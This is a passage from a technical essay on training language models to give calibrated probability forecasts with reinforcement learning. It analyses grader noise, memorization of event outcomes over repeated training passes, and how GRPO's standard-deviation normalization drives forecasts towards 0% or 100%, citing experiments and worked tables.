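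One method rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, and uses a different target for the confidence. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the reward compares its stated confidence in an answer with a mixture of whether that answer was right and the share of the eight answers that were right. Average accuracy was 60.8%, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128.

In mathematics, the share of right answers in a group of eight attempts is a useful target because each attempt can succeed or fail separately, so the share roughly estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem. But eight forecasts of the same election share one outcome, y, so averaging y over the group just gives y.

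### Two meanings of 70%

A 70% confidence in a mathematical answer and a 70% chance of a ceasefire are different kinds of probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes in a footnote that once a model has given its answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1. Any doubt comes from the model's limited information or computing power.

Someone without a computer might reasonably put the probability that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime at 60%, but a few moments of computation show that it is. In principle, more work can justifiably move confidence in any such claim to 0% or 100%. By contrast, part of the uncertainty about the ceasefire is aleatoric, so more work can't remove it, and a forecast that keeps moving towards 100% after using all the evidence is moving away from p.

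Confidences near 0% or 100% can therefore be appropriate in mathematics but a fault in forecasting. Ma and colleagues observed that RLCR pushed the model's stated confidences towards extreme values, and they consider this a flaw in the method. In mathematics it need not be one, since a model that could check its own work perfectly would give only 0% or 100%, whereas a perfect forecaster of elections would often give 60%.

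For this reason, RLCR's results also don't show that GRPO with a Brier term would work as well in forecasting, where the noise is in the world instead of in the model. They do show that the method can produce much better calibrated percentages, which counts against the idea that a squared penalty on a yes-or-no result must itself drive a model to extremes.

### Faulty graders and random outcomes

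Rewards in mathematics and coding also have some randomness, because graders make mistakes. A broken program can pass its tests, and an answer key can be wrong. Two papers from 2026 have nearly opposite conclusions about how much these mistakes matter.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue that grading errors slow learning without changing where it ends up, as long as the grader is better than chance. They measure a grader by J, the probability that it accepts a correct solution minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect grader has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the share of wrong solutions falls to zero when J is positive and rises to 100% when J is negative.

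One experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the grader's verdicts at random, with five training runs at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the validation problems.

| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
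| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is striking. The claim about the end point is less certain, because the runs made only two passes through the data and the noisy runs were still well behind when they stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure where the curves would have ended.

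Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the evidence that such training can tolerate wrong answers. Earlier researchers had reported good results from training on answers that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked one of those data sets and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting. Even with only 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy dropped by 1.5 points. With 50% wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more stable didn't eliminate the loss. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 errors in a sample of 600 database-query problems, and models trained on the corrected version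 scored 6 to 12 points higher.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they study different errors. Rad and colleagues draw errors at random, separately for each program. If the model writes eight programs for one problem, the correct ones still pass more often than the wrong ones, and the errors tend to cancel. A wrong answer key applies the same error to every attempt. All the correct attempts fail and only those that repeat the key's error succeed, so J is negative for that problem even if it is positive for the data set as a whole. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong keys were also mistakes that the model tended to make, so it matched them easily and received more than twice the reward it got from the correct keys.

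A forecasting outcome resembles both a wrong answer key and a random grading error. Like a wrong key, it is fixed, so every forecast of the event is scored against the same y, including on later passes through the data. But over many different events, outcomes follow the hidden probabilities, so their errors average out, as random grading errors do. A more careful grader could not remove this noise, because even an accurately recorded outcome is only one draw from p.

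Forecasting data can contain real grading errors too, when someone records the wrong outcome. If this happens to 5% of questions regardless of the result, events with a 95% chance are recorded as happening 90.5% of the time, and a model trained on enough of them with the Brier score will learn to forecast 90.5%. So random recording errors pull forecasts towards 50% and can't explain a drift towards the extremes.

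The robustness that Rad and colleagues describe would be a fault in a forecaster. For events with a 70% chance, the 1-or-0 reward is in their terms a grader with J = 0.4, because it rewards "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Their theory therefore predicts that the model will eventually stop answering "no". For a mathematics problem with an unreliable grader, that is the desired result, because the answer rewarded more often is the right one and the model should give it with full confidence. A forecaster trained this way would instead become certain of "yes" for events that have only a 70% chance.

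## Overfitting to a small number of past events

The Brier score favours the honest forecast on average over many events. But a training set has a limited number of events, and developers often train on it more than once, so a model can raise its reward by learning what happened in each case. This is a form of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples instead of a pattern that holds for new ones.

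### How a model memorizes an outcome

Take the SpaceX question from December, with its hidden probability of 66%, and suppose that the launch succeeds. Memorization would go roughly like this:

1. On the first pass through the training data, the model's answers range from 55% to 80%. Since the event happened, the update favours the 80% answer most.
2. On the second pass, the model gets the same text and the same outcome, and the update again favours the highest forecasts. The names and dates in the question identify the event, so the model can link them directly to "yes" and ignore the news articles.
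3. After more passes, nearly all the answers are close to 100%, and the reward approaches its maximum of zero.

A forecaster who gives 66% to many such events gets an average reward of −0.22. A model whose average reward on them is close to zero has memorized the outcomes. It has learned almost nothing about the next launch, except perhaps to predict success, which would be wrong about a third of the time.

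Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once because, they write, it "learns the future" on later passes, but they give no figures for this. Lee and colleagues cite that paper when they warn that forecasts become extreme after enough passes, so their warning is not independent evidence.

A similar process has been measured better in models that learn to predict the next word of a text. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an added table that stores separate information for each short sequence of words. During the first pass through the training text, the models improved equally on that text and on new text. When the training text was repeated, they kept improving on it but stopped improving on new text, or got worse. The gap between the two jumped at the start of each pass, and rare word sequences accounted for much of it. If a rare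 sequence has only one continuation in the training text, each repetition raises the probability the model gives that continuation and lowers the probability of all others, much as repeating a question pushes the forecast towards its one recorded outcome.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether overfitting happens separately for each sequence. At the start of the second pass, they stopped training the model to predict what followed a random 2% of three-word sequences. For those sequences, the gap between training text and new text grew by 0.007 during that pass, compared with 1.018 when training on them continued. Other sequences were almost unaffected. Overfitting therefore came from repeating individual examples rather than from a general decline of the model. But repetition alone was not enough to cause it, because the gap stayed small in models without the added table.

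### The cost of copying past outcomes

Suppose that a model has seen n independent events, all with hidden probability p, and forecasts a new one by copying their average outcome. If four of five events happened, for example, it forecasts 80%. The average is right in the long run, but it depends on luck, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Adding this to the loss that nobody can avoid gives

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n).

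Copying a single outcome therefore doubles the unavoidable loss, and copying 100 outcomes adds only 1%. The table also shows how often the copied average is exactly 0% or 100%:

| Past events (n) | Expected score, p = 0.5 | Average is 0% or 100% | Expected score, p = 0.9 | Average is 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.180 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.300 | 6% | 0.108 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.263 | under 0.01% | 0.095 | 12% |
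| 100 | 0.253 | under 0.01% | 0.091 | under 0.01% |

A small sample can produce extreme forecasts even if nothing in the reward or the algorithm favours them. For example, if five independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, there is a 59% chance that all five happen. If they do, a model that copies their average will give the sixth event a 100% chance.

Using one past outcome as the forecast is better than always answering 50% only if the event's true probability is above about 85% or below about 15%. If the true probability is 70%, a model needs to average at least six past outcomes to do better than answering 50%.

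### Why there are so few similar events

The United States has held 20 presidential elections since 1948. If they were all alike, forecasting their average outcome would give an expected loss only 5% higher than knowing p. But a model can't learn much about forecasting from elections whose results were in its earlier training data, so developers mostly use events from after its knowledge cutoff. For example, the roughly 10,000 training questions in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* date from August 2024 to December 2025, a period with one presidential election. The forecasts that Ye and colleagues used for training run from August 2025 to February 2026, a period with none.

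Lee and colleagues call this problem sparsity. Elections in other countries provide more examples, but under different circumstances. The essay *election forecasting* contrasts elections with sports and weather, where forecasters get new results every day and have decades of records. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that elections are so rare that even comparing good forecasters could take decades.

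Many loosely similar events can be a better guide than a few very similar ones. Suppose that the right forecast for a close election is 50%, and that the model can copy the average outcome of either five very similar elections or 100 looser comparisons that each had a 60% chance. Copying the five adds 0.05 to its expected score, where lower is better. Copying the 100 adds about 0.012, of which 0.01 comes from their chances being ten points too high and 0.002 from luck. But the model benefits only if it treats the 100 elections as examples of the same kind of event. If it remembers each one by the candidates' names, it has only one outcome to learn from for each question.

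### A thousand questions about one economy

A model can learn less from a training set than the number of questions suggests if their outcomes depend on one another. Lee and colleagues give the example of economic indicators, many of which rise and fall together with the world economy. If a model is trained on a thousand such questions during a boom, all its examples come from that one boom, and its forecasts may fail in a recession.

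The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. If every pair of outcomes has correlation r, the average of n outcomes varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent outcomes. For a thousand questions, this gives:

| Correlation between outcomes | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

Even a correlation too weak to notice in a handful of questions reduces the effective sample size by nine-tenths. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of questions is equivalent to at most ten independent ones, so adding more eventually hardly helps. The formula only describes how well we can estimate a shared frequency from the outcomes. A thousand economic questions can still teach a model other things, such as which indicators tend to move first.

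Prediction markets also split single events into several questions. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for training a forecaster, includes a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid that becomes three questions: whether Paris wins, whether Madrid wins and whether they draw. Once a model has learned the result from one of them, it can answer the other two. Showing each question only once therefore doesn't fully prevent memorization, because the same event can come up again in another question.

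Reusing an event can also help. Ye and colleagues trained one model on forecasts from several dates for each of 1,028 events, and another on forecasts from a single date for each of the same events. On later events, the first model had a better Brier score, 0.626 compared with 0.668. They used the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2 and covers questions with several options. The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled.

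Both models learned from the same outcomes, so the extra dates helped by showing the model what the evidence looked like at different times. They may also have helped by reducing repetition. Both runs processed the same number of questions at each training step, so the single-date model was trained on each exact question almost four times as often and had more opportunity to memorize. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

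### Two passes in the Tinker recipe

*Forecasting with RL* also reports the results of two runs that did repeat their questions. The company Thinking Machines wrote it for Tinker, its service for training language models. The data are yes-or-no prediction-market questions with news summaries. The 1,024 training questions come from events that closed before 20 October 2025, and the 256 validation questions come from events first recorded on or after that date. All questions about the same event are in the same set.

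The recipe trains on 16 questions at a time and has the model forecast each one 32 times, so one pass takes 64 steps and the full run of 128 steps makes two passes. The reward is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Thinking Machines ran the recipe once with each of two models and reports these average rewards on the validation questions:

| Forecaster | Step 0 | Step 64 (end of first pass) | Step 96 | Step 128 (end of second pass) |
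|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.7998 | 0.8262 | 0.8071 | 0.8294 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7952 | 0.8413 | 0.8309 | 0.8475 |
| Always 50% | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| Always the training base rate | 0.7709 | 0.7709 | 0.7709 | 0.7709 |

Both models got worse in the first half of the second pass, then recovered and finished slightly above their scores from the end of the first pass. Nearly 90% of each model's total improvement came in the first pass, and the recipe suggests stopping there to save time.

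The dip probably isn't the start of overfitting. GLM-5.3 had a larger dip during the first pass, before any question was repeated, when its reward fell from 0.8224 at step 32 to 0.8058 at step 48. The scores evidently vary by one or two hundredths for other reasons. The second-pass gains of 0.003 and 0.006 are smaller than that variation, so they don't show that the second pass helped.

Thinking Machines does not report calibration, but its figures show that the models' forecasts did not all move to 0% or 100%. At the end of training, Qwen's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 75.3% of cases. If every forecast had been 0% or 100%, its reward would have been 0.753 instead of 0.829. By the same calculation, GLM's would have been 0.783 instead of 0.848. Some forecasts may still have become too extreme, perhaps more often on the training questions.

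### When repetition does harm

A simple model shows how the number of passes, the size of each update and the number of similar events interact. Suppose that events of some kind have a 70% chance and the model starts by forecasting 50%. Each pass moves its forecast one fifth of the remaining distance towards the average outcome in the training data. After it has moved a share w of the whole distance, its expected Brier score exceeds that of the honest forecast by

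(1 − w)² × 0.04 + w² × 0.21/n.

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second comes from the luck of the n outcomes.

| Passes | Forecast if the one event happened | Extra loss, 1 past event | Extra loss, 20 past events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.168 | 0.009 |

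With one past event, the first pass helps slightly, but the second leaves the model worse than before training. With 20 similar events, even ten passes help. Larger updates have the same effect as more passes. If each pass moved the forecast half the remaining distance, one pass over a single event would raise the extra loss to 0.063. Real training is much less regular, but the calculation shows why no single number of passes is safe for every data set.

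The closest real parallel may be models that predict clicks on advertisements, which also learn probabilities from noisy yes-or-no outcomes. They often start to overfit as soon as they begin a second pass through the training data. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022) links the problem to fast optimization and to sparse features, such as the identity of an individual product. The best results came from a single pass. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2023) reports that earlier experiments eliminated the problem by making the features less sparse. Names and dates in a forecasting question could cause overfitting in the same way as product identities, though click models are built quite differently from language models.

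Studies of text prediction also find that more data makes repetition safer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the gap after two or three passes shrank by more than a factor of ten as the training text grew from 6 million to 994 million tokens. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) derives the same result mathematically for the simpler case of linear regression. For forecasting, the relevant dataset size is the number of independent events that share a pattern, which can be much smaller than the number of questions.

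The evidence on whether larger models overfit sooner is mixed. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which studied an alternative kind of text generator, found that they did. In the click experiments, the number of parameters had no obvious effect.

Limiting capacity is unlikely to prevent memorization in forecasting, because there is little to memorize. The Tinker recipe uses LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a library for training language models, recommends small LoRA add-ons for reinforcement learning because each attempt yields only about one bit of information. At that rate, 1,024 yes-or-no outcomes amount to at most 1,024 bits, and even a small add-on typically has millions of parameters, enough to store them all. The add-on's small size therefore probably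 isn't what protected the Tinker runs.

Reinforcement learning in mathematics tolerates far more repetition. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed while reducing the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times caused clear overfitting. *Prompt replay* (2026) trained a model on the same 32 problems at every step, and the expected overfitting didn't occur. This is weak evidence because the model was from the Qwen 2.5 family, which can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. These figures can't serve as limits for forecasting, where memorization does more harm.

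Training on too few noisy outcomes can also push forecasts toward 50%. Levy trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and they consistently ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy attributes this to outcomes being too noisy for training at that scale. Repeated training on the same random outcomes does not always produce extreme forecasts either. Bereket and Leskovec trained a model on the results of gene experiments, and it stayed calibrated through 16 passes over the data.

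## How a normalization step in GRPO favours extreme forecasts

Bereket and Leskovec also trained a model on the same gene experiments with standard GRPO, and it became extremely overconfident. It had the same reward as the models that stayed calibrated and saw the outcomes just as often, so memorization alone can't explain the difference. The cause was GRPO's standard-deviation normalization, which Levy regrets keeping.

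### The formula and the reasons for dividing

GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The numerator is the plain advantage from the earlier examples. The division puts every group on the same scale, so a typical advantage is about 1 whether the rewards in a group differ by thousandths or by tenths.

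The subtraction saves computing power. Older algorithms estimate the expected reward with a second model, called a critic, which is usually as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead, as the developer DeepSeek explains in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, gives the usual argument for the division, which is that it keeps the learning signal reliable when rewards are rare by emphasizing the differences between answers to the same question. If one of eight attempts at a mathematics problem is right, that attempt's advantage is 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it. If four of the eight are right, the division raises each right attempt's advantage only from 0.5 to 1.

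Researchers disagree about whether this division helps in mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and proposes a variant without it called Dr. GRPO. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each question. They prove that it can speed up learning if each question has a single correct answer and training on one question doesn't interfere with another. In their experiments it helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but made no clear difference to one with 7 billion. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found little effect in mathematics. But when the rewards were noisy scores from another model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety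 of the answers.

In mathematics, the dispute is about how much the model should learn from each question. Each question has a fixed answer, so dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplies all the advantages in the group by the same positive number, and correct answers still have the highest advantages. A forecasting question can resolve either way, and the rewards are more spread out for one outcome than for the other. The division therefore scales the "yes" and "no" updates by different amounts, which changes the balance between them that a proper score relies on to favour the true probability.

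### Two forecasts of a 70% event

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and GRPO samples two answers, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event happens (7 in 10) | Event does not happen (3 in 10) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 90%, without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
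| Standard deviation of the two rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Advantage of 90%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the overconfident 90% forecast gains a little in seven cases and loses four times as much in the other three. Its expected advantage is negative, so training makes it less likely. With the division, each gain and each loss counts as 1. The 90% forecast gains more often than it loses, so training makes it more likely.

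This happens with any two unequal rewards, because each lies exactly one standard deviation from their mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also note, in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, that dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between two rewards. Their paper studies a different problem with GRPO.

Without the division, training favours the higher of two forecasts only if p is above their midpoint, which is 80% here. With the division, the higher forecast has an expected advantage of 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 50%. A forecast of 99% would beat one of 90% by the same margin as 90% beats 70%. The absolute-error reward has the same fault. The Brier score is still proper, but the division removes the information that makes it proper before the model learns from it.

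### Separate weights for "yes" and "no"

Larger groups keep more information, because the division preserves the relative sizes of the advantages within a group. It still changes the balance between the two outcomes. Take the four forecasts from the first example of training, again for an event with a 70% chance:

| Forecast | Expected advantage without division | Expected advantage with division |
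|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.01 | −0.65 |
| 65% | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| 75% | +0.01 | +0.30 |
| 85% | −0.01 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the two forecasts closest to 70% do best, and equally well. With it, the highest forecast does best.

Bereket and Leskovec give a general formula for this. Let r(q,1) be the reward for forecast q if the event happens and r(q,0) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards over the model's forecasts in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the typical standard deviations within a group. With the division, the expected advantage of q is approximately

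(p/σ₁) × (r(q,1) − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀) × (r(q,0) − μ₀).

Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the true expected advantage. (In practice, the software adds a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Ye and colleagues express the same distortion as a change in the probability that the model is learning. Training acts as if the event's chance were

p′ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

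For the four forecasts above, σ₁ is 0.068 and σ₀ is 0.157, so p′ is 84%. The rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those updates, which penalize overconfidence, more than the others.

### How the distortion feeds on itself

The two standard deviations depend on where the model's forecasts are. Near 70%, raising a forecast by one percentage point increases the Brier reward by about 0.006 if the event happens and reduces it by about 0.014 if it does not. When the forecasts cluster tightly around some value q, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is therefore close to q/(1 − q), which is 7/3 when q is 0.7.

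The logarithmic score gives the same ratio, and so does any other smooth, strictly proper score. For the honest forecast to be optimal, the gain from raising q slightly if the event happens, multiplied by q, must balance the loss if it doesn't, multiplied by 1 − q. So for all these scores,

odds of p′ = (odds of p) × (odds of q),

where the odds of a probability are the probability divided by one minus itself. For an event with a 70% chance, this gives:

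| Forecasts cluster around | Training acts as if the chance were |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% |
| 93% | 97% |

The target is always above the current forecasts. If the model reaches the correct forecast of 70%, training pulls it towards 84%, and when it reaches 84%, the target is 93%. Forecasts stop rising only at the highest value the model can give. For an event with a 55% chance, each step multiplies the odds by only 1.22, so forecasts rise more slowly but end at the same value. Forecasts for events with less than a 50% chance drift towards zero in the same way.

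The table covers the case where the forecasts are close together. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two standard deviations are equal and the distortion disappears. A model whose forecasts vary widely could therefore at first learn the right probability, and then become overconfident as its forecasts converge.

Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern when they estimated advantages numerically for an event with a 70% chance, using the logarithmic reward and groups of 1,000 forecasts. The divided advantages were nearly correct when the forecasts were evenly spread. They were too high for overconfident forecasts when the group was concentrated around 70%, and the error was larger when it was concentrated near 100%. The formula for p′ gives 70%, about 82% and about 99% for these three distributions.

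### Which parts are proved

Bereket and Leskovec prove that, without the division, GRPO's expected advantage for every forecast is exactly (G − 1)/G times its true value, where G is the number of answers in the group. With four answers, every expected advantage is three quarters of its true value, so the order and relative sizes of the advantages stay correct.

Their formula with the division is an approximation that assumes a large group and ignores the connection between a group's mean and its standard deviation. Ye and colleagues later proved that the formula holds in the limit as the group grows, including for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Their proof covers a single update from a fixed distribution of forecasts, and they don't claim that it shows where training will end.

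They also point out that the distortion is not always overconfidence. In the first row of the table above, the training target is 50%, which is less extreme than the true chance of 70%. They prove that the target is at least as extreme as the true chance when rewards vary less for likelier outcomes. This condition holds when forecasts cluster on the correct side of 50%.

For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec estimated advantages, again for an event with a 70% chance, but did not train a model. The bias looked similar, and they suggest that it extends to strictly proper scores in general. Others have trained models with a Brier reward. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division from their Brier-trained forecaster in 2025, for example, the share of its forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% to 7.9%.

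### Twenty categories with known probabilities

The first of Bereket and Leskovec's two training experiments used artificial data, so the true probabilities were known. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each question in the category had that probability of a yes outcome.

The "language model" was only a table that listed, for each category, the chance of giving each of 99 answers, from 1% to 99%. The reward was the logarithmic score.

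With the division, the model learned to answer 99% for categories with a true probability above one half and 1% for those below. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239. Without the division, the forecasts matched the true probabilities and the ECE was 0.002.

Each category had about 500 questions, enough to estimate its probability to within a few percentage points. Sparse data and memorized outcomes therefore could not have caused the extreme forecasts, which appeared even though the reward was proper.

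The figure of 0.239 is also close to what complete collapse should produce. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those above 50% average 75%, 24 points below a forecast of 99%.

The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% did not reveal the fault, because it was 75% for both versions, about the best possible on this data. Ranking was somewhat worse with the division. The chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not, counting ties as half, was 0.82 without the division and 0.75 with it. The collapsed model gave the same 99% forecast to a category where events happened 55% of the time as to one where they happened 95% of the time.

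### Predicting gene experiments

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real laboratory results. The results came from a study that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to suppress about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed in individual cells. Each prompt contained the name of the suppressed gene and a list of 15 genes that characterize some aspect of the cell's state. The model then output a probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing the gene would strongly affect those 15 genes. The effect was strong in half of the examples.

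This task is closer to event forecasting than the artificial one, since each question has only one recorded result and the model must generalize from other genes. Each training batch contained 512 questions with four answers each, and training made up to 16 passes over the data. The test used genes whose suppression had not appeared in training:

| Algorithm | ECE | Ranking measure | Correct side of 50% |
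|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

The three versions without the division were well calibrated on the new genes, even though they had been trained on each result about 15 times. With the division, the ECE was eight times as high.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested all four models at step 180, when the other three had their best validation rewards. Standard GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, but they deliberately used the later version to see what the algorithm converges to. The figure of 0.292 comes from that version. A developer who watched the validation reward would have stopped sooner and probably had a less overconfident model.

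### PPO, RLOO and clipping

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) are two alternatives to GRPO. PPO trains a critic to predict the reward and subtracts its prediction. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example with forecasts of 70% and 90%, they give the 90% forecast these advantages, assuming that both forecasts are equally common and that PPO's critic has learned their true average reward:

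| Algorithm | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| GRPO without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| RLOO | +0.08 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| PPO | +0.22 | −0.58 | −0.02 |

The RLOO figures are exactly twice those for GRPO without the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two methods always differ only by a constant factor, G/(G − 1). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) concludes that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes what a model learns but the choice of baseline does not. RLOO's good calibration therefore adds little independent evidence. PPO's good calibration adds more, because its baseline comes from a trained critic that has no access to the outcome.

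GRPO and PPO share another step, called *clipping*, that could in principle bias the forecasts too, because it ignores part of the reward signal. Developers often update a model several times on one batch of answers, and they use clipping to keep it from changing too much. Once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, the training objective gives no further incentive to move it in that direction.

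Bereket and Leskovec tested whether clipping causes the overconfidence, using the artificial data. They trained each algorithm with one update per batch, which involves no clipping, and with ten updates per batch at clipping limits of 20% and 0.1%. The 0.1% limit is so tight that it clips very often. Standard GRPO had an ECE of 0.239 in all three cases, so it was just as overconfident without clipping. For the other algorithms, the settings with clipping raised the ECE by at most 0.003. In the gene experiment, all four algorithms used clipping and three were well calibrated. The researchers had also removed GRPO's adjustment for answer length, another possible cause, from all four.

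### A replication on real events

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched for news and forecast real events, with 16 answers in each group. They trained it with the Brier reward and with the logarithmic reward, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, and the untrained model scored 0.731.

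| Reward | Division | Brier score | Unusable forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | 13 |

With either reward, training with the division made the model worse, and training without it made the model better. The share of questions on which the top-ranked outcome was correct didn't differ significantly. A breakdown of the Brier score showed that most of the damage was to calibration. The division made the models more confident but left them about as good at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

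Part of the 0.090 gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable forecasts, which receive the worst possible score of 2. The model trained with the division produced 121 of them. Leaving out the unusable forecasts on both sides reduces the gap to about 0.04, while the gap under the logarithmic reward stays at about 0.09. So in these runs the division harmed the probabilities under both rewards, but less under the Brier reward. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs.

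Ge and colleagues argue for the division, but their proof assumes that a given answer to a question always gets the same reward. A forecast's reward is not fixed until the event resolves, so their argument does not contradict these results.

### Ranking pairs of forecasts

An earlier training method for forecasters discards the size of errors by design. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had each of two 14-billion-parameter models forecast resolved Polymarket questions twice. For each of the 9,427 questions on which a model's two forecasts differed, they marked the forecast closer to the outcome as better. They then trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without using a numerical reward.

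If an event does not happen, a forecast of 4% ranks above both 8% and 95%, and DPO receives the same label for both pairs. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% will beat one of 70% in seven cases out of ten, but the labels don't show that each loss is four times as large as each win in Brier score. GRPO with two answers loses the same information. Squaring the errors can't affect training on ranked pairs, because it doesn't change which of two errors is smaller. Turtel and colleagues remark that the squared error in the Brier score limits overconfidence by penalizing large misses more heavily, which is true of the score they used for evaluation but not of training on ranked pairs.

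Two features of the method should reduce the harm. First, the models produced all their pairs before training began, which prevented the feedback loop that occurs in GRPO, where each update changes the forecasts in the next group and the comparisons move steadily outward. Second, DPO measures its changes against the original model, and conflicting labels limit the preference it trains into the model. That limit is loose at the setting used in this study, though. If 90% beats 70% in seven comparisons out of ten, the DPO formula reaches its optimum only when the model's odds of choosing 90% over 70% have grown about 4,800-fold. Four or five passes of training probably stop far short of that.

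Both models improved on 2,300 later questions. Phi-4's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200, and the score of a version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.212 to 0.197, where lower is better. Control models trained on randomly ranked pairs scored 0.214 and 0.212.

The forecasts also became more extreme. For the DeepSeek model, the share within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share that missed by more than about 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The study reports no calibration measure, but these figures allow a rough check. The model gained about nine close forecasts for every additional bad miss, and the ratio for Phi-4 was almost the same. Calibrated forecasts of around 90% would produce a similar ratio, so there is no clear sign of the overconfidence that ranking could encourage.

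## Results of training on real events

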